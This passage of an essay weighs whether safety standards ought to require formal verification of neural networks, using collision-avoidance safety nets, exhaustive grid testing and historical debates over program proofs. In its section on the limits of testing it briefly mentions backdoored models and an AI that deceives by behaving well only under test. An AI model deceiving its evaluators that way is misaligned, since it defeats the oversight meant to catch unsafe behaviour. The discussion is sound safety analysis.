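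### A fallback where the proof fails

Damour and colleagues took the table itself as the requirement. Aviation authorities have already accepted it, so the applicant has to show only that the new system gives the same advisories. Their design works as follows:

1. Engineers cut the input space into boxes, using the grid values of the table as the borders.
2. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that every advisory the network can give there is one that the table gives there. It starts with DeepPoly, a fast abstract interpretation tool that answers "yes" or "unknown".
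3. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, work on the boxes that DeepPoly left open.
4. Every box still without a proof goes into the *safety net*, together with its part of the original table.
5. In flight, a simple check module looks up whether the current encounter lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the table supplies the advisory. If not, the network does.

If the verifier proves the property in 950 of 1,000 boxes, finds counterexamples in 20 and times out on 30, the safety net stores the last 50. A better verifier might prove the property in the 30 undecided boxes and reduce the safety net to 20. The aircraft gets an acceptable advisory either way, and the only drawback of the weaker verifier is that the safety net needs memory for 30 more boxes. In most other projects, after 30 timeouts the applicant would have to find other evidence or ask the certifier to accept a gap.

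The design tolerates inconclusive results, but if the verifier wrongly reports a box as proved, the check module will rely on the network where it is wrong. The applicant therefore still needs a sound verifier and must allow for rounding errors. The check module and the table are conventional software, which DO-178C covers.

Damour and colleagues tried this on 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about a quarter of an hour per network, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. For the original networks, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kB, which at 24 bytes per box is about 40,000 boxes, or 13 percent. The lists were much smaller for networks the team trained to match the table more closely. The paper reports about 4 kB for each of its two best networks, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives 162 kB and 39 kB for the same two. All of these lists are far smaller than the table,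 which takes up several gigabytes.

The number of boxes was manageable because the team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters where they had already lost vertical separation. Damour and colleagues say the chosen speeds are the worst case "most of the time", so other speeds are sometimes worse. Without these restrictions, there are about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many, and the exact solvers would need more than 600 years at the same rate. Verifiers are far faster now, and the work is easy to divide among many computers, but nobody seems to have published a safety net for the full system.

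Using the table as the requirement also means that the safety net overrules the network wherever it departs from the table's advisories, even if the network's advice is better. Katz and colleagues note that the networks can sometimes outperform the table because they respond smoothly between its grid points, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* mentions earlier alerts as an advantage.

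### Checking every grid point

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a 2026 version that needs no verifier. It covers two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones. The team ran every network on every grid point of its table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

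| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

In flight, the system moves each encounter to the nearest grid point before it consults the corrections or the network. The set of possible inputs is therefore finite, so testing every input is equivalent to a proof. Exhaustive testing also avoids many rounding problems, provided the team runs the test on the final program and hardware.

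The DLR team argues that this satisfies several EASA objectives by construction, including the one on generalisation (LM-04), which local robustness proofs can't meet alone. Here the developer knows that the system has zero error at every grid point.

This guarantee doesn't cover the error from rounding an encounter to the nearest grid point. HCAS has 41 grid values for the intruder's bearing, about 9 degrees apart, so the system can misplace the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 10,000 feet, that is nearly 800 feet to one side. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so they might give a different advisory. Damour and colleagues' proofs cover the space between grid points, which is still an advantage over exhaustive testing.

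The DLR team also warns against treating its sizes as estimates for the real product. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds, for example. A grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, over 20,000 times as many as the HCAS grid.

### Evidence from failed proofs

Verification can also be useful when it shows that a network is wrong. Cofer describes how Marabou was used to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also found a case in which the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A developer can act on such a finding immediately, without trusting the verifier.

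Collins has also demonstrated a fallback that doesn't rely on proofs. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around the intruder. Separate software predicts where both routes lead and chooses which one the aircraft follows. The demonstration included a deliberately defective network. This arrangement can handle networks too complex to verify, but its safety depends on the predictions and the backup planner.

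Formal verification is also promising for surrogate models, which replace a slow calculation with a fast network. Ducoffe examined a surrogate that predicts stresses, with 216 inputs and 81 outputs. For about 45 percent of the test data, the network was not locally stable, meaning that changes of up to 5 percent in the inputs could push an output past its limits. Although this is a poor result for the network, it is useful evidence because an engineer could go back to the slow calculation in those cases. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* applies abstract interpretation to networks of this kind.

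All of these examples come from aviation. It is hard to find a case in rail, medicine or the power grid where a company or regulator has used a proof about a network as evidence.

### What the cases have in common

Engineers can interpret the inputs in these cases, so they can specify, for example, that a growing sign of wear shouldn't lengthen a bearing's predicted life. The collision-avoidance networks, unlike the bearing networks, also have few enough inputs for boxes to cover the whole input range.

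Most of the networks also have a reference to check them against. The table gives an accepted advisory for every encounter, and the slow calculation that a surrogate replaces gives a value for every input. The reference supplies the specification, which verifiers can't help write, and can also serve as the fallback.

But if an accepted reference exists, the product may not need a network. The usual reason for using one is to save memory or computing time, and other methods can do that too. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the ACAS Xu tables without changing any advisory. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts are stored only once. Checking a property on it takes a few standard operations and gives an exact counterexample if the property is false. The paper reports that the result is small and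 fast enough for embedded computers. If that holds up in a full product, the networks in the best-known success of neural network verification will be unnecessary.

In camera images, however, no conventional program recognises pedestrians as well as a network does, so there is no reference to compare the network with and no equally good fallback.

Cofer proposes starting with simple networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs. These could qualify for use up to level A, the most critical, if the developer follows a full learning assurance process and justifies the absence of unintended behaviour. That justification could come from formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Cofer doesn't expect complex networks to meet these objectives yet.

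Regulators have started with low-criticality systems, as the FAA did with the Collins cruising-altitude network, where there was little reason to ask for a proof. There would be much more reason to ask for one in collision avoidance. But EASA's initial cap is level C, so applicants in Europe probably can't yet submit the networks that researchers have verified most thoroughly.

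## Should standards require formal verification?

A general requirement to prove properties of neural networks would be hard to defend today. It would either keep most camera-based systems off the market or let them through with proofs too narrow to show that they are safe. A requirement is easier to defend for networks with a few physical inputs, because a proof can cover every input they may receive. Supporters and opponents of a requirement also often have different proofs in mind. Prominent advocates of mandatory guarantees want proofs about how an AI system affects the world, but most verifiers analyse only the network.

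### What tests can't rule out

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for guarantees. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper. They start from the limits of testing, which can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that none is left. ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model may also contain a planted backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger.

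Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support modest claims. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This conclusion is only probable because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of passing the test. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes three million miles without a failure.

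Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed. If two detectors each miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million. A developer needs about 3,000 failure-free tests to support the figure for each detector, but about three million to test the pair directly. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the same fog blinds both detectors, the joint failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

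These estimates also assume that conditions in service resemble those in the tests. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and a deceptive AI system might behave well only when it recognises a test. For dangerous systems, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want guarantees based on an explicit model of the world. Their criticism of testing is fair, but much of it also applies to robustness proofs around a sample of test images.

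### Does severe harm call for proofs?

Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already face rigorous certification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems that can do as much harm should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to show that their systems meet them. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

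Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of the 17 authors, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AGI) that lacks provable or at least quantitative safety bounds, just as the US bans the sale of drugs that lack such bounds.

Neither drug safety nor structural engineering offers a precedent for requiring formal proofs. Drug makers get their safety figures largely from clinical trials, which are statistical tests on samples of patients. Structural engineers calculate loads from approximate models and add a safety margin.

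Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of a formal proof. Where such a limit is out of reach, they would accept an estimate of it that improves with more computing. A standard that followed them could set a maximum rate of harm without prescribing how to show compliance. The severity of the harm is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't determine which kind is strongest for a given system.

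### What the advocates want proved

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and provides a certificate that others can audit. The world model must cover every future effect that matters for the specification, and its simplifications should be conservative if possible.

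For a collision-avoidance network, the specification might limit the probability of a mid-air collision. The world model would need to include how both aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and how pilots react to advice. Proving local robustness requires no such model. The closed-loop proofs discussed earlier come closer to proving such a specification, but their results can change with the assumed behaviour of the pilot.

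A standard that required only robustness proofs would therefore give these advocates little of what they want, and their arguments don't automatically support such a standard.

Another argument for a mandate is that it would create a market for well-tested, qualified verifiers, which few companies have a reason to pay for as long as no regulator requires proofs. But demand can grow without a mandate. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the recent surge of interest in software verification mainly to AI coding, because programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI agents write for them and the same agents make verification faster. A mandate could also distort the market, since applicants would favour the verifier that gets the most products approved, which may not be the one that finds the most faults.

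### The older dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists had a similar argument about ordinary software decades ago. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, exposing errors as they do. They argued that nobody would do this with proofs about programs, because those proofs are long, shallow and tedious. As an example, they imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification.

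They rejected the reply that air traffic control and missile systems are important enough to justify the effort, arguing that high stakes don't make it possible to verify a large, flexible system. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, instead of perfection. The paper found support among practitioners. In a *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager at a services company, thanked the journal for an article that explained why not to seek formal proofs of the company's programs.

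Part of this argument is outdated. De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verifiers were impossible and predicted that no verifier would ever return the message "VERIFIED". Neural network verifiers are automatic and routinely return that answer. A small program can also check proofs in place of a human reader, provided that people trust the program.

Their point about specifications has held up better. A program is formal but the need it serves is informal, so a person has to translate that need into formal terms, and no proof covers that step. The gap between the need and the program is wider for a pedestrian detector than it was for most software in 1979.

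Fetzer (1988) raised a more philosophical objection in *Program verification*, arguing that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee how a program will behave on a machine, because running it is a physical process. *Editorial Process Verification*, a hostile reply in the same journal, objected that verification had never been meant to provide an absolute guarantee. That answers Fetzer, but it also weakens the case for a mandate that treats a proof as conclusive.

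Lamport, in a *Letter to the Editor* about the 1979 paper, complained of a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and naive faith in verification. Ladkin (2019), looking back on the dispute in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, found the 1979 paper's account of how mathematical proofs differ from program proofs largely accurate. Ladkin also noted that Lamport had made a similar observation but drawn a different conclusion. A standard can avoid the false choice by treating a proof as one piece of evidence among several.

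### False assurance

De Millo and colleagues also asked what a programmer would learn from the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would learn that the program matches its specification, but not how safe it is or what happens outside the conditions the specification covers. They warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so it fails badly when it does fail. Their example was Euclid, a programming language built for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A carmaker would be doing the same if it removed the second sensor because the camera's neural network had been verified.

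*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives an example of how little a correct proof may cover. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk to programming and software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 percent.

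Dickson is arguing against strong claims about AI safety, not about standards. One such claim is that a DNA synthesis machine could be proven unable to produce anything harmful. Dickson says this proof would require simulating entire human bodies. A commenter replied that the actual proposals were narrower, such as proving that the machine can't make certain listed pathogens. The narrower property is much easier to prove, but a buyer could easily mistake it for the broader one.

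Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the system they are using is the one the proof covers. This is a serious problem for a chatbot accessed over the internet, but more manageable for aircraft, because authorities already check whether the equipment matches the approved design.

These sources offer arguments and examples rather than measurements, as do more recent warnings, several of which come from supporters of formal methods. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes reactions to a post by an Anthropic engineer who had used an AI model to formalise some code and fix bugs in it. Some readers concluded that verification was now "a prompt away". Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds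 (2024) likes the method and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

Enthusiasts clearly read too much into proofs, but this doesn't show that a trained assessor would. A regulator would also need to know whether proofs mislead people more than test results do, because a report of a million passed tests can also create false confidence.

### Easier networks and neglected evidence

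A mandate would also change what developers build. De Millo and colleagues worried about programs made clean and tidy merely so that someone could verify them. The obvious way to make a neural network easier to verify is certified training, which also makes it less accurate.

A rough calculation shows when that trade is worthwhile. One of the CIFAR-10 networks from the section on size labels 57 percent of ordinary images correctly and is provably right on 35 percent under any change up to 8/255. Compare it with an ordinary network that gets 95 percent right but that an attacker can always fool. If a share p of all images comes from an attacker, the certified network gets more right when

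0.57(1 − p) + 0.35p > 0.95(1 − p)

This requires p to be above 0.52, so more than half of all images would have to come from an attacker. For the corresponding network at 2/255, which scores 84 and 66 percent, the threshold is about 15 percent. Even that is a lot for a car, although a simple count of errors ignores that an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment. A mandate with a large ε could well lead developers to make less safe products.

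Developers could also keep the network and choose a property that is easier to prove, for example by shrinking ε to a single brightness step. That wouldn't make the product worse, but the proof would be nearly useless.

Formal verification takes time and money away from gathering other evidence. In the Mars example, halving all the risks unrelated to software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 30 percent, twice the improvement that perfect software would bring. A team with a limited budget might do more for safety with better data, tests in fog or an independent monitor than with another thousand proofs. The strength of this objection depends on the product, and it is weak for the ACAS Xu networks, where each proof now takes minutes at most.

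### Would disclosing the assumptions help?

A standard could require applicants to publish the conditions under which a proof holds. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists such conditions for these proofs, which cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries and inputs under 64 MB, for single-threaded programs in a modelled computer with a fixed memory budget. The proofs show that a program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but not that the libraries have no other bugs.

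An expert can learn from this exactly what the proofs cover. Someone who remembers only "123 verified libraries" will overestimate it.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, had this problem with Windows 2000, which received a certificate at the fourth of seven levels in 2002. The published requirements behind the certificate assumed a non-hostile and well-managed group of users, which is unrealistic on the internet. A buyer could learn of this assumption by reading the requirements, but not from the level alone.

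Disclosure therefore works best when the claim includes its conditions. The company with the pedestrian detector from the automotive section would have to replace "formally verified" with "No change of up to 0.02 per pixel hides the pedestrian in 1,000 of 5,000 test images. The other 4,000 have no proof." This is harder to misread, and it gives the assessor something to ask about. A developer could still choose a weak property, though, and accurately describe an irrelevant proof.

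### Will proofs become cheaper?

AI has already made formal verification of ordinary software faster. In *Prediction*, published in December 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to transform the economics of formal verification. Kleppmann argued that an AI model's invalid proofs do no harm, because a small proof checker rejects them and makes the model try again. The proofs of the 123 libraries followed ten months later. Anthropic notes that such work used to take experts years, and EconoTimes reports that this project took a few weeks.

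According to Keles, Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, for the project. That is about four million lines per entry point, 200 times the length that De Millo and colleagues thought no one would read. Rocq's kernel checks the lines, so nobody has to read them.

Most of these savings don't apply to verifying a network's weights. The main cost of a software proof used to be expert labour, which AI can replace. A neural network verifier already needs no expert to write the proof, and its main cost is computing time. AI can help write better verifiers, as Vibecheck shows, but the verification problem remains NP-hard.

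Specifications were also easier to obtain for the software project. Anthropic started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned their expected outcomes into properties. "Does not crash" is a meaningful property for any program, but no comparable property would show that a network recognises pedestrians. Tolmach and Klaus write that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Wayne (2026), a long-time teacher of a formal specification language, likewise writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that one needs to have a property before one can verify it. Dickson had expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling, and so far that looks right.

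ISO 26262 recommends, but does not require, formal verification for the most critical conventional code in a car. If an AI model can prove in weeks that such code never crashes, a standard could reasonably require that proof for the program that runs a network, even where it can't require a proof about the weights.

### Middle courses

A standard has several options between ignoring proofs and requiring them everywhere:

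| Option | Closest precedent | What happens after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are accepted but optional | Railway and aircraft software | The developer uses other evidence |
| Proofs are required above a risk level | The top levels of the Common Criteria | The product fails at that level |
| Proofs are required for functions with a few physical inputs | None in the Common Criteria or the railway standard | A fallback takes over for the inputs without a proof |
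| Developers must report undecided results | Only partial: the Common Criteria's published assumptions | The developer reports it |

Standards can accept formal verification without requiring it. EN 50128, the European railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, highly recommends formal proof at the two highest safety levels, but developers can use an approved combination of other techniques instead. Some choose proofs because they save work elsewhere. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers proved the safety-critical software correct step by step from its specification and dropped the usual unit tests. DO-333 gives aircraft developers a similar choice. Keeping verification optional suits neural networks because the tools often time out, but it doesn't push reluctant developers to try them. It also works only if regulators explain how much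 credit a proof earns, which aviation authorities have yet to do for neural networks.

Standards could require formal verification above a given risk level. The Common Criteria, for example, have levels from EAL1 to EAL7. From EAL6, the developer has to supply a formal model of the product's security policy. EAL7 also requires a formal specification, a formal high-level design and a proof that the two correspond, but not a proof of the code. Few products reach that level. Vendors who can't meet EAL7 can usually sell their product with a lower certificate, whereas an aircraft maker can't choose a lower safety level for a critical function.

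Requiring formal verification for high-risk functions would in effect ban neural networks from any that verifiers can't handle. Tegmark would welcome that for AGI. Whether the ban makes sense for a pedestrian detector depends on what would replace the network. If the alternative is a human driver who has more accidents, the ban would lead to more deaths.

**Standards should require formal verification for functions with a few physical inputs.** The Common Criteria and the railway standard grade products by assurance or safety level, but for neural networks, ease of verification matters more because it determines whether a proof can cover the whole domain. A rule could read, "For every combination of inputs in the stated range, the applicant shall show that the output is acceptable or that a fallback takes over." The collision-avoidance design that keeps part of its lookup table would comply,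 and a timeout would only increase its memory use. The rule would also allow exhaustive testing on a grid if the system rounds its inputs to that grid.

The rule should depend on whether someone can write the input range and the acceptable outputs as formulas. If it depended on a fixed number of inputs, developers might add another to avoid it. The regulator or an industry committee should set the properties, because applicants would tend to choose ones they can prove. Of the four options, only this one would make proofs compulsory where current tools can usually produce them.

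**Required reporting.** The Common Criteria publish the assumptions behind a certificate, but not how often an analysis failed to reach an answer. Anthropic went a step further and released specifications for targets that it could not prove. A standard could require every applicant who submits proofs about a network to report:

- how they chose the inputs, and how many they tried
- the property, including ε, and the time limit
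- the numbers of proofs, counterexamples, timeouts and crashes

This would take the applicant almost no extra work, because it already has the figures, and it would expose a company that mentioned only its successes. A committee could make reports comparable by fixing two or three values of ε for each type of product.

Turning the report into a limit on undecided results would be a mistake. A limit of 10 percent would exclude the wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 in the section on size, even though it may well be the more robust of the two.
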